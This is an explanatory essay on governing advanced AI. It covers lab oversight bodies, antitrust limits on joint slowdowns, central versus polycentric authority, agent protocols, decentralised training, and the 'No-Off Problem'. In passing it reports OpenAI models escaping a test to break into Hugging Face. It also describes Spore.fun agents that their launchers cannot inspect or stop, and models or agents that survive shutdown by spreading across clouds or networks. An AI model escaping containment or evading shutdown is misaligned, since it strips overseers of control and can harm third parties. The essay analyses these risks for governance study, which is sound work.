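| Check | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | Largely what directors and managers report | A chief executive, through the board | Possibly a supermajority of shareholders |
| Anthropic's founders | Themselves | Nearly everything | Any general proposal by investors | No outside shareholder |
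| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's board | Company safety records and Transluce's unredacted findings | The release of a model | The Foundation's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic selects it | Most of what risk staff see | Nothing, but it can publish | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI selects them | What OpenAI agrees to show | Nothing, but they can publish within limits | OpenAI |
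| Safety employees | The company | Their own work and much of their colleagues' | Little, beyond refusing and reporting | The company, within the law |
| California's attorney general | Voters | What a court orders the company to disclose | Conduct that a court finds unlawful | Voters |
| US government | Voters choose the president and Congress | What its agencies can demand | Federal purchases, and access to models | Voters, while courts can overturn its orders |

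The people who can best see the models can stop very little, and the company can remove most of them. The Transluce pilot partly addresses this problem. The OpenAI committee that can hold back a release receives the pilot's complete findings, including those about internal models. If Transluce has a dispute about access, it can take it directly to that committee. A law could do the same for every large developer by requiring it to admit evaluators chosen by a public body and paid from a levy on the industry. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, but the public body would be able to see inside every leading laboratory, and a government intent on control might want that ability for itself.

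### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could also restrain one another. Suppose delaying a new model by six months costs each of three developers $2 billion if all three delay, but $10 billion if only one does, because customers leave for its rivals. A developer willing to pay $2 billion for safety, but not $10 billion, will delay only if the others promise to do the same.

That promise may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products looks like one. Safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the Act is based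 on the assumption that competition serves the public and that only Congress can decide otherwise.

A company may still slow down on its own. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. Companies can usually warn one another about a security flaw and jointly ask the government for regulation. They run a greater legal risk if they exchange release dates or agree on a maximum level of capability. A court can infer an agreement from private meetings followed by matching delays, even without a written contract.

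Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between AI developers to limit capabilities. Three leading developers could set a limit just above their own models' capabilities, call it a safety rule, and use it to keep out a fourth. The agreement would both slow development and concentrate control. This is less likely if the limits are public, expire on a fixed date, apply equally to newcomers, and do not affect prices.

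The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, by letter, that it does not intend to challenge a plan. But the letter does not bind customers, who can sue for three times their losses. Congress could give companies firmer protection, as it did in 1984 when it reduced the damages they could owe over joint research if they notified the government of it. A similar law for safety agreements could require a public body to approve each agreement.

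Such protection needs political support. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To slow down together, the companies would therefore have needed legal protection granted by a government whose president opposed the idea.

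## One central authority or many overlapping ones

If AI developers cannot lawfully agree among themselves to slow down, somebody else has to set the limits. Some writers favour a central authority, such as a national or international project that alone builds the most capable systems. Others favour polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies have overlapping powers.

### Polycentric governance

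The idea comes from research on American cities. Around 1960 many reformers thought that regions such as Los Angeles had too many governments, and wanted to merge their cities, counties and special districts. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that such a region might already work as a polycentric system, with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The centres form a system to the extent that they take account of one another, for example by competing, signing contracts or taking disputes to a mediator. Whether they do so has to be checked in each case.

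*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) defines a polycentric system as one with both many centres and an overarching set of rules. If the hospital, the insurer and the payment firm each interpret "authorised on" in their own way and nobody can settle the dispute, their system is fragmented. It becomes polycentric if they stay independent but accept a common definition and an arbitrator.

Federalism, which divides government between a nation and its states or provinces, is one form of polycentric governance. Polycentric governance also includes bodies without a territory, such as professional associations and standards organisations. A ministry with ten regional offices is not polycentric, because the ministry can take back the power it gave them.

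Ostrom and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding how large a governing unit should be.

| Criterion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the unit cover everything it must control? | Pasadena could not stop smog that formed across southern California, so counties and then the state took on much of the work |
| Efficiency | Is the unit large enough to do the work cheaply? | Small cities can share a machine that paints road markings |
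| Representation | Do the people affected have a say? | A city that releases sewage downstream may ignore the people who live there |
| Self-determination | Do local people choose the arrangement? | Residents vote on whether to form a city |

These criteria can conflict. They also apply separately to paying for a service and producing it, since a city can pay for mosquito spraying but hire a private company to do it. Similarly, a government could require safety tests for AI models and pay several independent laboratories to run them.

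Research on policing later gave the idea some support. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom, a political economist married to Vincent Ostrom, and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities. They found no case where a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. But regions were more efficient when only a few organisations ran radio communications and crime laboratories, so the best size depended on the task.

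### Elinor Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom also studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles common to the arrangements that lasted. The table applies them to the shared claims system and to agents that meet on the open internet.

| Principle | Shared claims system | Agents on the open internet |
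|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Three known members | Nobody knows all the agents or their principals |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Staff know what each field should mean | One protocol serves thousands of different uses |
| People subject to the rules can help change them | Members can vote, but patients cannot | Most users have no vote |
| Monitors answer to the users | Members can check a shared log | Each platform watches its own part |
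| Penalties increase with repeated breaches | A warning, then a fee, then suspension | A banned agent can return under a new name |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator | A lawsuit, if the victim can find the operator |
| Governments respect the group's right to organise | Yes, within insurance and competition law | This varies by country |
| Small bodies sit within larger ones | A contract, under an insurance regulator | Few bodies link firms, protocols and states |

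The principles suit a small group of organisations with common rules much better than an open network. They also depend on users being harmed by their own misconduct. Fishers who take too many fish will catch fewer next year, so they have a reason to watch one another. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's rules. The criterion of control implies that the test needed oversight from a body covering both companies.

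### The argument for a central authority

The argument has four premises.

1. Some AI capabilities would be catastrophic in many people's hands.
2. Rules that restrict those capabilities fail if even one developer ignores them.
3. In an emergency, separate authorities would act too slowly or work against one another.
4. Only an authority with power over every developer can prevent these failures.
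5. Therefore, there should be such an authority.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known argument for a premise like the first. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it, and a few people would use the bomb even if they suffered badly for it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing harm, the world cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in global output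 of more than half for over a decade.

The risk of a catastrophe grows with the number of organisations that have a dangerous model. If each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 0.3% with three organisations and more than 99.99% with 10,000.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an earlier draft, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is moving in this direction and warned against relying too much on governance.

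The premise about defection holds only for some rules. If ten developers must all keep a model secret and each has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that the secret gets out is about 40%, and one failure can undo the other nine developers' work. But an insurer that tests its claims agent protects its own customers even if every other insurer skips the test.

In emergencies, too, each arrangement has advantages. Several people who can each stop their own part of a system may act faster than one distant official. A single decision covering the whole system is more useful when stopping one part achieves little, as when an agent copies itself between three cloud providers and survives on whichever acts last. The power to make that decision can have a time limit, though the limit may not hold. The Roman Republic normally limited dictators to six months, but Sulla and later Julius Caesar held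 the office without that limit.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Bostrom himself notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is known to have had one, partly because of treaties and partly because the materials are hard to produce. This happened without a single authority over all states. For dangerous biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that people would not need their own machines. Monitoring those companies would require much less power than governing all of biology, and advanced chips might offer a similar point of control for AI.

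### A design for an international project

The most detailed proposals for central control concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, and companies would build the models under contract. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

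The US would hold 52% of the project's equity, the other eight founders 15% together, and other countries and companies the rest. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the US could decide ordinary questions alone and the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would require two-thirds of the votes, so the US would need support from members holding another 14.7% of the votes.

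Non-voting shares could undo this check. Companies may buy some of the 23% of equity on offer, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the count excluded those shares, the US would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The summary of the proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would let any four of them block a decision, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard.

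Other protections are physical. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and could use a kill switch in the data centres. Forethought concedes that the US might reject the kill switches. An alternative is to let each country disable only the chips it owns.

*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) also describes a narrower international project that would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that can do AI research, and leave other parties to develop useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

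### The argument against a central authority

Under a central authority, anyone who wants to misuse AI needs to control only one project rather than several. Success gives them control over the strongest systems in the world, which is especially dangerous according to the argument about AI-enabled coups.

It also removes the rivals best able to notice abuse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the technical skill and the motive to expose one another. If each of three rivals had an independent 30% chance of discovering a secret loyalty in a model, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 66%. Without those rivals, discovery depends on insiders, foreign competitors and whichever inspectors the project admits.

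Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models. A single project could keep its best models for itself and leave everyone else far behind. Its managers could promise to let many companies sell access to the models, but they could later break that promise without losing customers to a competitor.

The third danger is undetected error. If five countries test models in different ways, one may catch a fault that the others miss, and officials can compare the results. A central authority that chooses a bad test applies it to every model, and officials have no other results to compare. *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) warns that a central institution could be slow and brittle, and that states might lock in an inadequate structure. Centralisation also has advantages, including efficiency and political power, and it may stop companies from choosing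 the most lenient regulator. Cihon, Maas and Kemp therefore conclude that much depends on the institution's exact design.

The effects of a single Western project on safety are also less certain than its supporters suggest. Western developers would no longer race one another, but China might respond by speeding up. A larger project could afford better security, but spies would try harder to break in. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it called the question very unclear.

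Forethought's later proposal does not simply reverse this judgement, because an international project may be safer than one run by the US government alone, even if well-regulated private companies would be safer than either. It has since become more hesitant about the international project, partly because it now expects a milder acceleration of AI research and more commercial pressure to make AI follow human intentions. Both judgements rest on forecasts and comparisons with other institutions, because nobody has run such a project.

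### Local institutions under a few central rules

Alex Chalmers takes a middle position in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He argues that most questions about AI concern its use in a particular field, and that people learn the answers through practice. Oncologists, for example, find out how well a model works in cancer care by using it. If a tool were unsafe, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use it, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital could buy a different product. Central rules would cover the few problems that extend beyond any one field, such as the security of the strongest models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

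One precedent is irrigation in eastern Spain. Farmers' associations divide each canal's water, and disputes between communities go to a tribunal that has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

Chalmers admits that local bodies cannot end the concentration of power among the few companies that build the strongest models. These bodies can only make the companies satisfy several institutions at once, and even that depends on alternatives being available. If three developers supply nearly every medical product, a licensing body that rejects all three may leave doctors with nothing comparable.

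Professional bodies may also protect their own interests. A reader of the article objected that taxi drivers might call driverless cars unsafe because they fear for their jobs. One answer is to let a profession report dangers and set conditions but give an independent body the final decision on a ban.

Chalmers also cites Elinor Ostrom's view that cities and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel without waiting for a global treaty. The comparison works well for hospital safety, where each improvement helps by itself, but less well for model theft, because strong security at other laboratories does not make up for a model stolen from one.

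*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes balancing power among people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems, which it calls the four "societal actors". It considers five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. These include some forms of influence that market share doesn't measure. For example, a company with few customers could still shape what a government's officials believe.

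Treating AI as a separate actor is more doubtful. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say the claim is about what AI does in society, not whether it is a person. But a balance of power requires actors that do not control one another, and a developer can retrain its model or switch it off. Counting the developer and its model as two powers could make a concentrated system look balanced.

### Economies of AI agents

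A central authority that watches for one very capable model might miss general intelligence that arises from many ordinary models working together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". In its example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. No agent could do the whole job alone. If such a network could handle a wide enough range of tasks, it would have general intelligence even though none of its members did.

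This is a problem for rules that apply only to large training runs. The international project would require approval for runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, but a million agents could be built on smaller models trained below that limit. Developers would also have no clear moment to run a safety test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that work closely together.

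The proposal has four layers of protection: market rules, safeguards in each agent, monitoring and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check payments and other consequential actions before they took effect. Prices and penalties could discourage harmful behaviour without an official directing every agent.

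Somebody has to run the gateways and set the penalties. A market with a million independent agents can still have a single operator who decides which of them may trade. Separate operators under common minimum rules would reduce that power, provided that agents banned from one market could not move to the most lenient one.

How urgent this is depends on how AI develops. The paper cites evidence that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person under three hours, but the best agents now often complete tasks that take a day or more. General ability may therefore appear in a single system first. It is still plausible that cheap specialized models will do much of the work, because few businesses will pay for the strongest model to do routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

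### Whether more rules reduce control

Adding authorities can also leave nobody able to act. The powerless committees and the shift of control to suppliers described earlier are two examples. Frimpong argues that regulation can also scatter authority across a company's departments and slow its decisions. On the Saturday of the 400 refusals, the insurer's legal, compliance and technology departments might each have had a duty to raise concerns but no power to suspend the agent.

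The evidence does not yet support the claim that regulation causes this. Frimpong cites an earlier study of companies in which many AI governance roles were advisory and poorly resourced. This fits the hypothesis, but companies with complicated systems may both attract more rules and have more trouble controlling those systems. The Kiteworks survey about stopping misbehaving agents has the same limitation, because it does not compare companies under lighter and heavier rules.

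Researchers could use the EU's delay to check this. They could time how long banks take to suspend a supplier's agent before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, repeat the exercise afterwards, and compare the change with that in similar banks outside the EU. Frimpong does not oppose regulation and recommends giving those responsible for AI a real veto. Several outside bodies can oversee an insurer without paralysing it if one named person there can suspend the agent at once.

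### Who governs the agent protocols

The protocols that connect agents are a practical test of shared governance. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that Anthropic created to connect models to tools. Its eight founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

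The table follows the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. Prices are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Price | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A board seat each, with full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can stand for a shared board seat and join committees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
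| Associate, for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | Free | Can take part in projects, but has no vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation announced 18 new Gold members in February 2026 and four more later in the year. At list prices, these 22 companies together pay $4.4 million to share one board seat, while the Platinum members together pay $2.8 million for eight. If the board has nine equal votes and decides by majority, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can pass any decision without the other four votes. The foundation also gave each Platinum member one representative on the committee that reviews new projects.

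No single company has a majority, and these five compete fiercely, so the arrangement prevents any one of them from rewriting the rules alone. It offers much less protection to outsiders whose interests differ from those of all five. According to MCPowered, a website about the protocol, its maintainers still direct its technical development day to day. A small software firm can propose a change and argue for it in public, or pay for Silver membership and join a working group. A nonprofit hospital can apply to be an Associate. There is no membership level for patients, and the listed rights do not include an appeal to anyone outside the foundation.

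Google gave the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which carries tasks between agents, to the Linux Foundation as a separate project. InfoQ (2025) lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the project's members. When IBM joined A2A's technical steering committee in August 2025, the other members were Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. MCP and A2A have formally separate governing bodies, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon sit on both.

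Because the protocols are open, a dissatisfied firm can copy one and change it, but the copy is of little use if the firm's customers and suppliers keep using the original. By Elinor Ostrom's principles, the main weakness is that most people affected by the rules cannot help change them. The foundation could let Silver members and public-interest groups elect voting board members, and let an independent panel hear complaints about decisions that exclude someone.

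### Which decisions need a centre

A decision needs a central authority when one party's failure can harm everyone or when the parties cannot act effectively on their own. It is better left to several bodies when local knowledge matters, when the effects of mistakes stay local, or when people need another body to turn to. The table applies these tests.

| Decision | Central or not | Reason |
|---|---|---|
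| Minimum security for the most dangerous models | Central | A thief needs only one weak laboratory |
| Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Central, with outside review | Developers could otherwise move to the most lenient country |
| An order to halt an agent that spreads between clouds | Central, for a limited time | The agent can survive wherever it still runs |
| Formats for agent identities and emergency contacts | One common standard, several operators | Messages must work everywhere, but one company need not hold every record |
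| Tests that a model must pass | Central minimum, several testers | Different testers can catch different mistakes |
| Use of AI in medicine, insurance or schools | Not central | The people who do the work know most about its risks |
| The meaning of a field in a claims system | Not central | Its members can agree on a definition and correct it quickly |
| Investigation of the central authority | Not central | It should not judge its own conduct |

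A central authority can regulate organizations without owning them. A government can set a security standard for five developers without merging them, just as a regional smog authority can limit refineries' emissions without buying the refineries. A shared standard is efficient, but that is a weak reason to let its owner decide who may use it.

Whether one project should build the most capable AI is harder to settle. The case for a single project is stronger if one leak or accident could be catastrophic and inspectors cannot detect violations in time. If governments can enforce common limits on several developers, there is less reason to have only one, because rivals can then still expose abuse. A country that is unsure could start with enforceable limits and independent inspection, because merging several projects later is easier than breaking up one that already controls the strongest AI.

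## Systems with no central operator

Governance by overlapping authorities still depends on somebody at each centre who can receive an order and carry it out. Such a person is harder to find in decentralised AI, which spreads the training, hosting or ownership of a system across so many participants that no single operator runs it. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that most regulation fails when nobody can receive the order, or when the person who receives it has no power over the system.

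### Six layers and two gaps

Their six layers overlap with those described earlier but treat training, identity and ownership separately.

| Layer | Under central control | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company keeps the trained parameters and sells access | Anyone can download, alter and share them |
| Training | One company's data centres | Strangers' computers, connected over the internet |
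| Compute | A cloud provider that knows its customers | A market where anyone can rent out a machine |
| Agent software | The provider sets the instructions and tools | Anyone can copy and change it, and some agents alter their own settings |
| Identity | A named person or company | No traceable person |
| Ownership | One party can change or stop the agent | Token holders vote, or nobody can override the agent |

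A system can be hard to govern even if some of its layers are centralised. For example, an agent that runs a downloaded model on an ordinary cloud service can move to another host when a regulator pressures the first.

The lack of a central operator can lead to two failures. In an accountability gap, investigators cannot identify anyone who should answer for the system. In an incapacitation gap, they can identify someone, but that person cannot change or stop the system. Both differ from the responsibility gaps discussed earlier, where the people involved are usually known and the dispute is about whether they deserve blame.

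Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, a group of AI agents that issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and pay for their own computing. An agent creates offspring when the market value of its token passes a threshold, and the group has produced five generations. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, take their money or switch them off.

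This account comes from the researchers' own earlier study of the system, and it shows only that the people who launched the agents have lost control of them. The agents still need hosts who accept their payments and buyers who want their tokens, and they would stop if they lost either.

### Tornado Cash

The main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, which involves no AI. It is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed amount into a shared pool, keeps a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The more people use a pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

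At first, the developers could rewrite the pools' code. They gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to Willett's (2024) opinion for a US appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. At least 20 contracts could never be changed again. Other parts could still change, including the register of relayers, who forward withdrawals for a fee.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that code nobody can control is not "property" that the Treasury may block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

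Criminal cases against the developers continued. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024. Pertsev has appealed, and DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports hopes for a hearing in 2027. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The judge heard Storm's request for an acquittal in April 2026, and prosecutors asked to retry the other two charges in October, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

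The pools kept working throughout, but far fewer people used them. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that weekly transactions fell by more than 90% within a month on all three blockchains studied. Its weekly data show no rebound after the sanctions ended, although its summary mentions a partial recovery. *Regulating decentralized systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), however, found that deposits minus withdrawals returned to earlier levels or higher in most pools. The lasting effect on the amount of money in the pools is therefore less certain than the fall in transactions.

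Tornado Cash may make the law look more effective than it would be against a dangerous AI model. A mixer needs many users to hide each one's transactions, so each user who left made the service worse for the rest. A model that helps people design weapons would be just as harmful to its victims if 90% of its users left. On the other hand, a model needs chips and electricity for every answer, whereas a smart contract costs its developers nothing to keep on a blockchain that others maintain.

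The case also shows that an incapacitation gap can be a choice. Identifiable people could change the pools until 2020, and a law could have required them to keep a way to correct serious faults. American law now gives developers some reason to give up that control instead. The law firm BCLP's note *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the ruling may not protect groups that keep some control. Crypto Valley Journal also reports a Justice Department official as saying that the department will not authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised protocols that merely automate transactions between users.

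### What decentralised training has achieved

A company can train a model in several places and keep full control of it, as Google and OpenAI have done across their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training and reserves "decentralised" for training with no central point of control. By mid-2025, start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million.

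| Model | Parameters | What the network did | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Trained a model from scratch | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Improved an existing model by reinforcement learning | Anyone |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Trained a model from scratch | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | Trained a model from scratch, in pieces | Anyone |

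*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size, though the models differed in their data and training methods. The comparison models included Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The results are good evidence that strangers can train a sound model over ordinary internet connections, but the network is still years behind the leading developers.

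A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model of this kind is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model learns from, which works out to roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, or about 1,000 times as many, and the largest runs since then have probably used more.

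In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. That would require far more participants, and the commercial incentives may not favour it. The company behind INTELLECT-2 used 512 chips in a single cluster for its next large model, INTELLECT-3.

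Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant-72B but has a more radical design. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained it for 40 days on 500 billion tokens. Each machine held only part of the model, so no participant needed a complete copy. The run still used a small set of "operator nodes".

### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers what would happen if such a network trained a dangerous model. A few people can shut down a company's data centre by cutting the power, but a model divided among many participants keeps running as long as those still online hold every piece between them.

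Suppose a model has eight pieces and 40 computers hold each one, for 320 computers in total. If each computer independently has a 90% chance of being offline, the chance that every piece survives somewhere is

(1 − 0.9⁴⁰)⁸ ≈ 0.89

The model would be slow but would probably still run. If the chance of being offline rises to 99%, the model's chance of survival falls to about 0.01%. Stopping it therefore requires nearly everyone to leave within a short time. Participants who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and a persuasive model might recruit new participants.

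Outsiders might be able to stop a training run by sabotaging it. Networks struggle to check every contribution, so some designs check a sample and destroy the contributor's deposit when they find bad work. Suppose the network checks one contribution in 20 and each deposit is $100. A bad contribution then costs $5 on average, which deters someone who wants to save $1 of computing. But a government could submit 100,000 bad contributions for about $500,000. Long points out that better checking would protect honest participants but also remove this way to stop training in an emergency. Sabotaging training also would not stop a finished model.

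Long, whose company builds these networks, still expects them to reduce overall risk. The public could see the training data and methods, smaller countries could own part of a leading model, and nobody could take a copy and remove its safeguards. Ordinary open-weight models lack that last protection, because one saved copy is enough to restart them anywhere. A model that exists only in pieces across a network would be permanently lost if the network disappeared.

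That advantage depends on the pieces being useless to a thief. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly scrambles the pieces while the network runs, in ways that cancel out, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. In the researchers' tests, repairing a model assembled from such pieces took at least 60% as much text as training one from scratch. This makes theft expensive but does not meet Long's standard, under which theft should cost more than training a new model. Participants who together held all the pieces could also defeat the method by colluding to copy them at the same moment.

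Long's estimate of how large these networks could grow is also optimistic. Bitcoin mining shows that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware. It used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw. But Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train models, and miners barely need to communicate, whereas computers training one model must exchange large amounts of data.

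### Who controls the votes

Removing the operator does not guarantee that many people share control. Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Two studies measured voting power in Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, a currency exchange: *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), by Johnnatan Messias and colleagues, and *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), by Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer.

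| Measure | Compound | Uniswap |
|---|---|---|
| Voting power of the ten largest voters (Messias and colleagues) | 57.9% | 44.7% |
| Voters who together hold a majority (Fritsch and colleagues) | 8 | 11 |

Low turnout reduces the number further. On average, fewer than three voters supplied half of the votes cast on a Compound proposal. In July 2024 a group of large holders won a vote to award about $24 million of Compound's tokens to an investment scheme the group had designed. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636. Only 13% of Compound's 10 million tokens were cast, so holders of less than 7% decided the matter. Turnout was also low at Tornado Cash, where most token holders had never registered to vote, according to Willett.

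These counts are approximate, because one person can own many accounts and an exchange's account can hold tokens for thousands of customers. They also don't reflect alliances between voters. Still, they are far below the thousands of independent voters one might expect from the number of token holders.

AI networks show a similar pattern. Bittensor, the blockchain network that supported Covenant-72B's training, pays participants in tokens for doing AI work and for judging it. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined all 64 of the network's active subnetworks and found that tokens were highly concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on how many tokens a participant had committed than on the quality of the work. They proposed capping the influence of the largest holders so that a majority would require a bigger coalition.

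One organisation could also stop the whole Bittensor network. In July 2024, after thieves stole about $8 million from users, the foundation that maintained the network protected users by halting transactions.

Long's plan to give participants ownership in proportion to their computing work has the same weakness. Someone who brought 331 machines to a run with 330 others of equal power would own just over half of the result. The five technology companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could gain control of almost any such network they joined. A limit on each participant's share would help only if the network could tell when several accounts belonged to one company.

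### Building limits into protocols

Hu and Rong propose regulating these systems through the protocols they run on. A protocol can prevent an action from taking effect, whereas ordinary laws set rules and punish people who break them. A barrier between lanes similarly works even on drivers who have never read the traffic rules.

They give two draft standards for Ethereum as examples. ERC-8004 creates registers of agents' identities, reputations and test results, and an unregistered agent cannot be found or build a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a payment until an evaluator confirms that an agent has done the work. A client can add conditions, such as a minimum reputation, and the payment fails if the agent does not meet them.

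In the insurance example, such a protocol could prevent a refusal from taking effect until an evaluator had checked the file, but it could not ensure that the evaluator understood "authorised on". A registered agent may also have no known human owner, so the register only partly establishes who is accountable.

A protocol can exercise power without anyone's consent, so Hu and Rong set four conditions for it. Tornado Cash is an example of how these conditions work in practice.

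| Condition | What it requires | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The people affected have authorised those who set the rules | Users joined the 2020 ceremony, but victims of theft had no say |
| Contestability | People can challenge and revise the rules | Nobody can revise the pools |
| Transparency | People can understand what the rules do, as well as read the code | The code is public, but few people can read it |
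| Non-domination | Nobody can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power | Nobody controls the pools, but a majority of votes controls other parts |

The second and fourth conditions can conflict. In May 2023 an attacker persuaded Tornado Cash's voters to approve a proposal that looked harmless but contained a hidden way to replace its own code. The attacker used this to create 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones, and could then take tokens that voters had locked up. The money in the main pools was safe from the captured vote because no vote could change the pools, but this also meant that nobody could correct them.

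A long delay before upgrades take effect is a possible compromise. If a change takes effect 30 days after a vote, users can inspect it and leave before then. But a dangerous agent would then keep running for 30 days after a vote to stop it, so an emergency pause would need a faster rule.

### The new rulers and the reach of the law

Without a central operator, power moves to the people who design the protocol, make the sealed chips and maintain the blockchain, and they may be less accountable to the public than a regulator is. Hu and Rong acknowledge this danger, as well as the danger that agents will move to a more permissive blockchain. They reply that these builders are fewer and easier to find than anonymous agents. That is a good reason to regulate the builders, but it also means that there are still people to whom ordinary law can apply.

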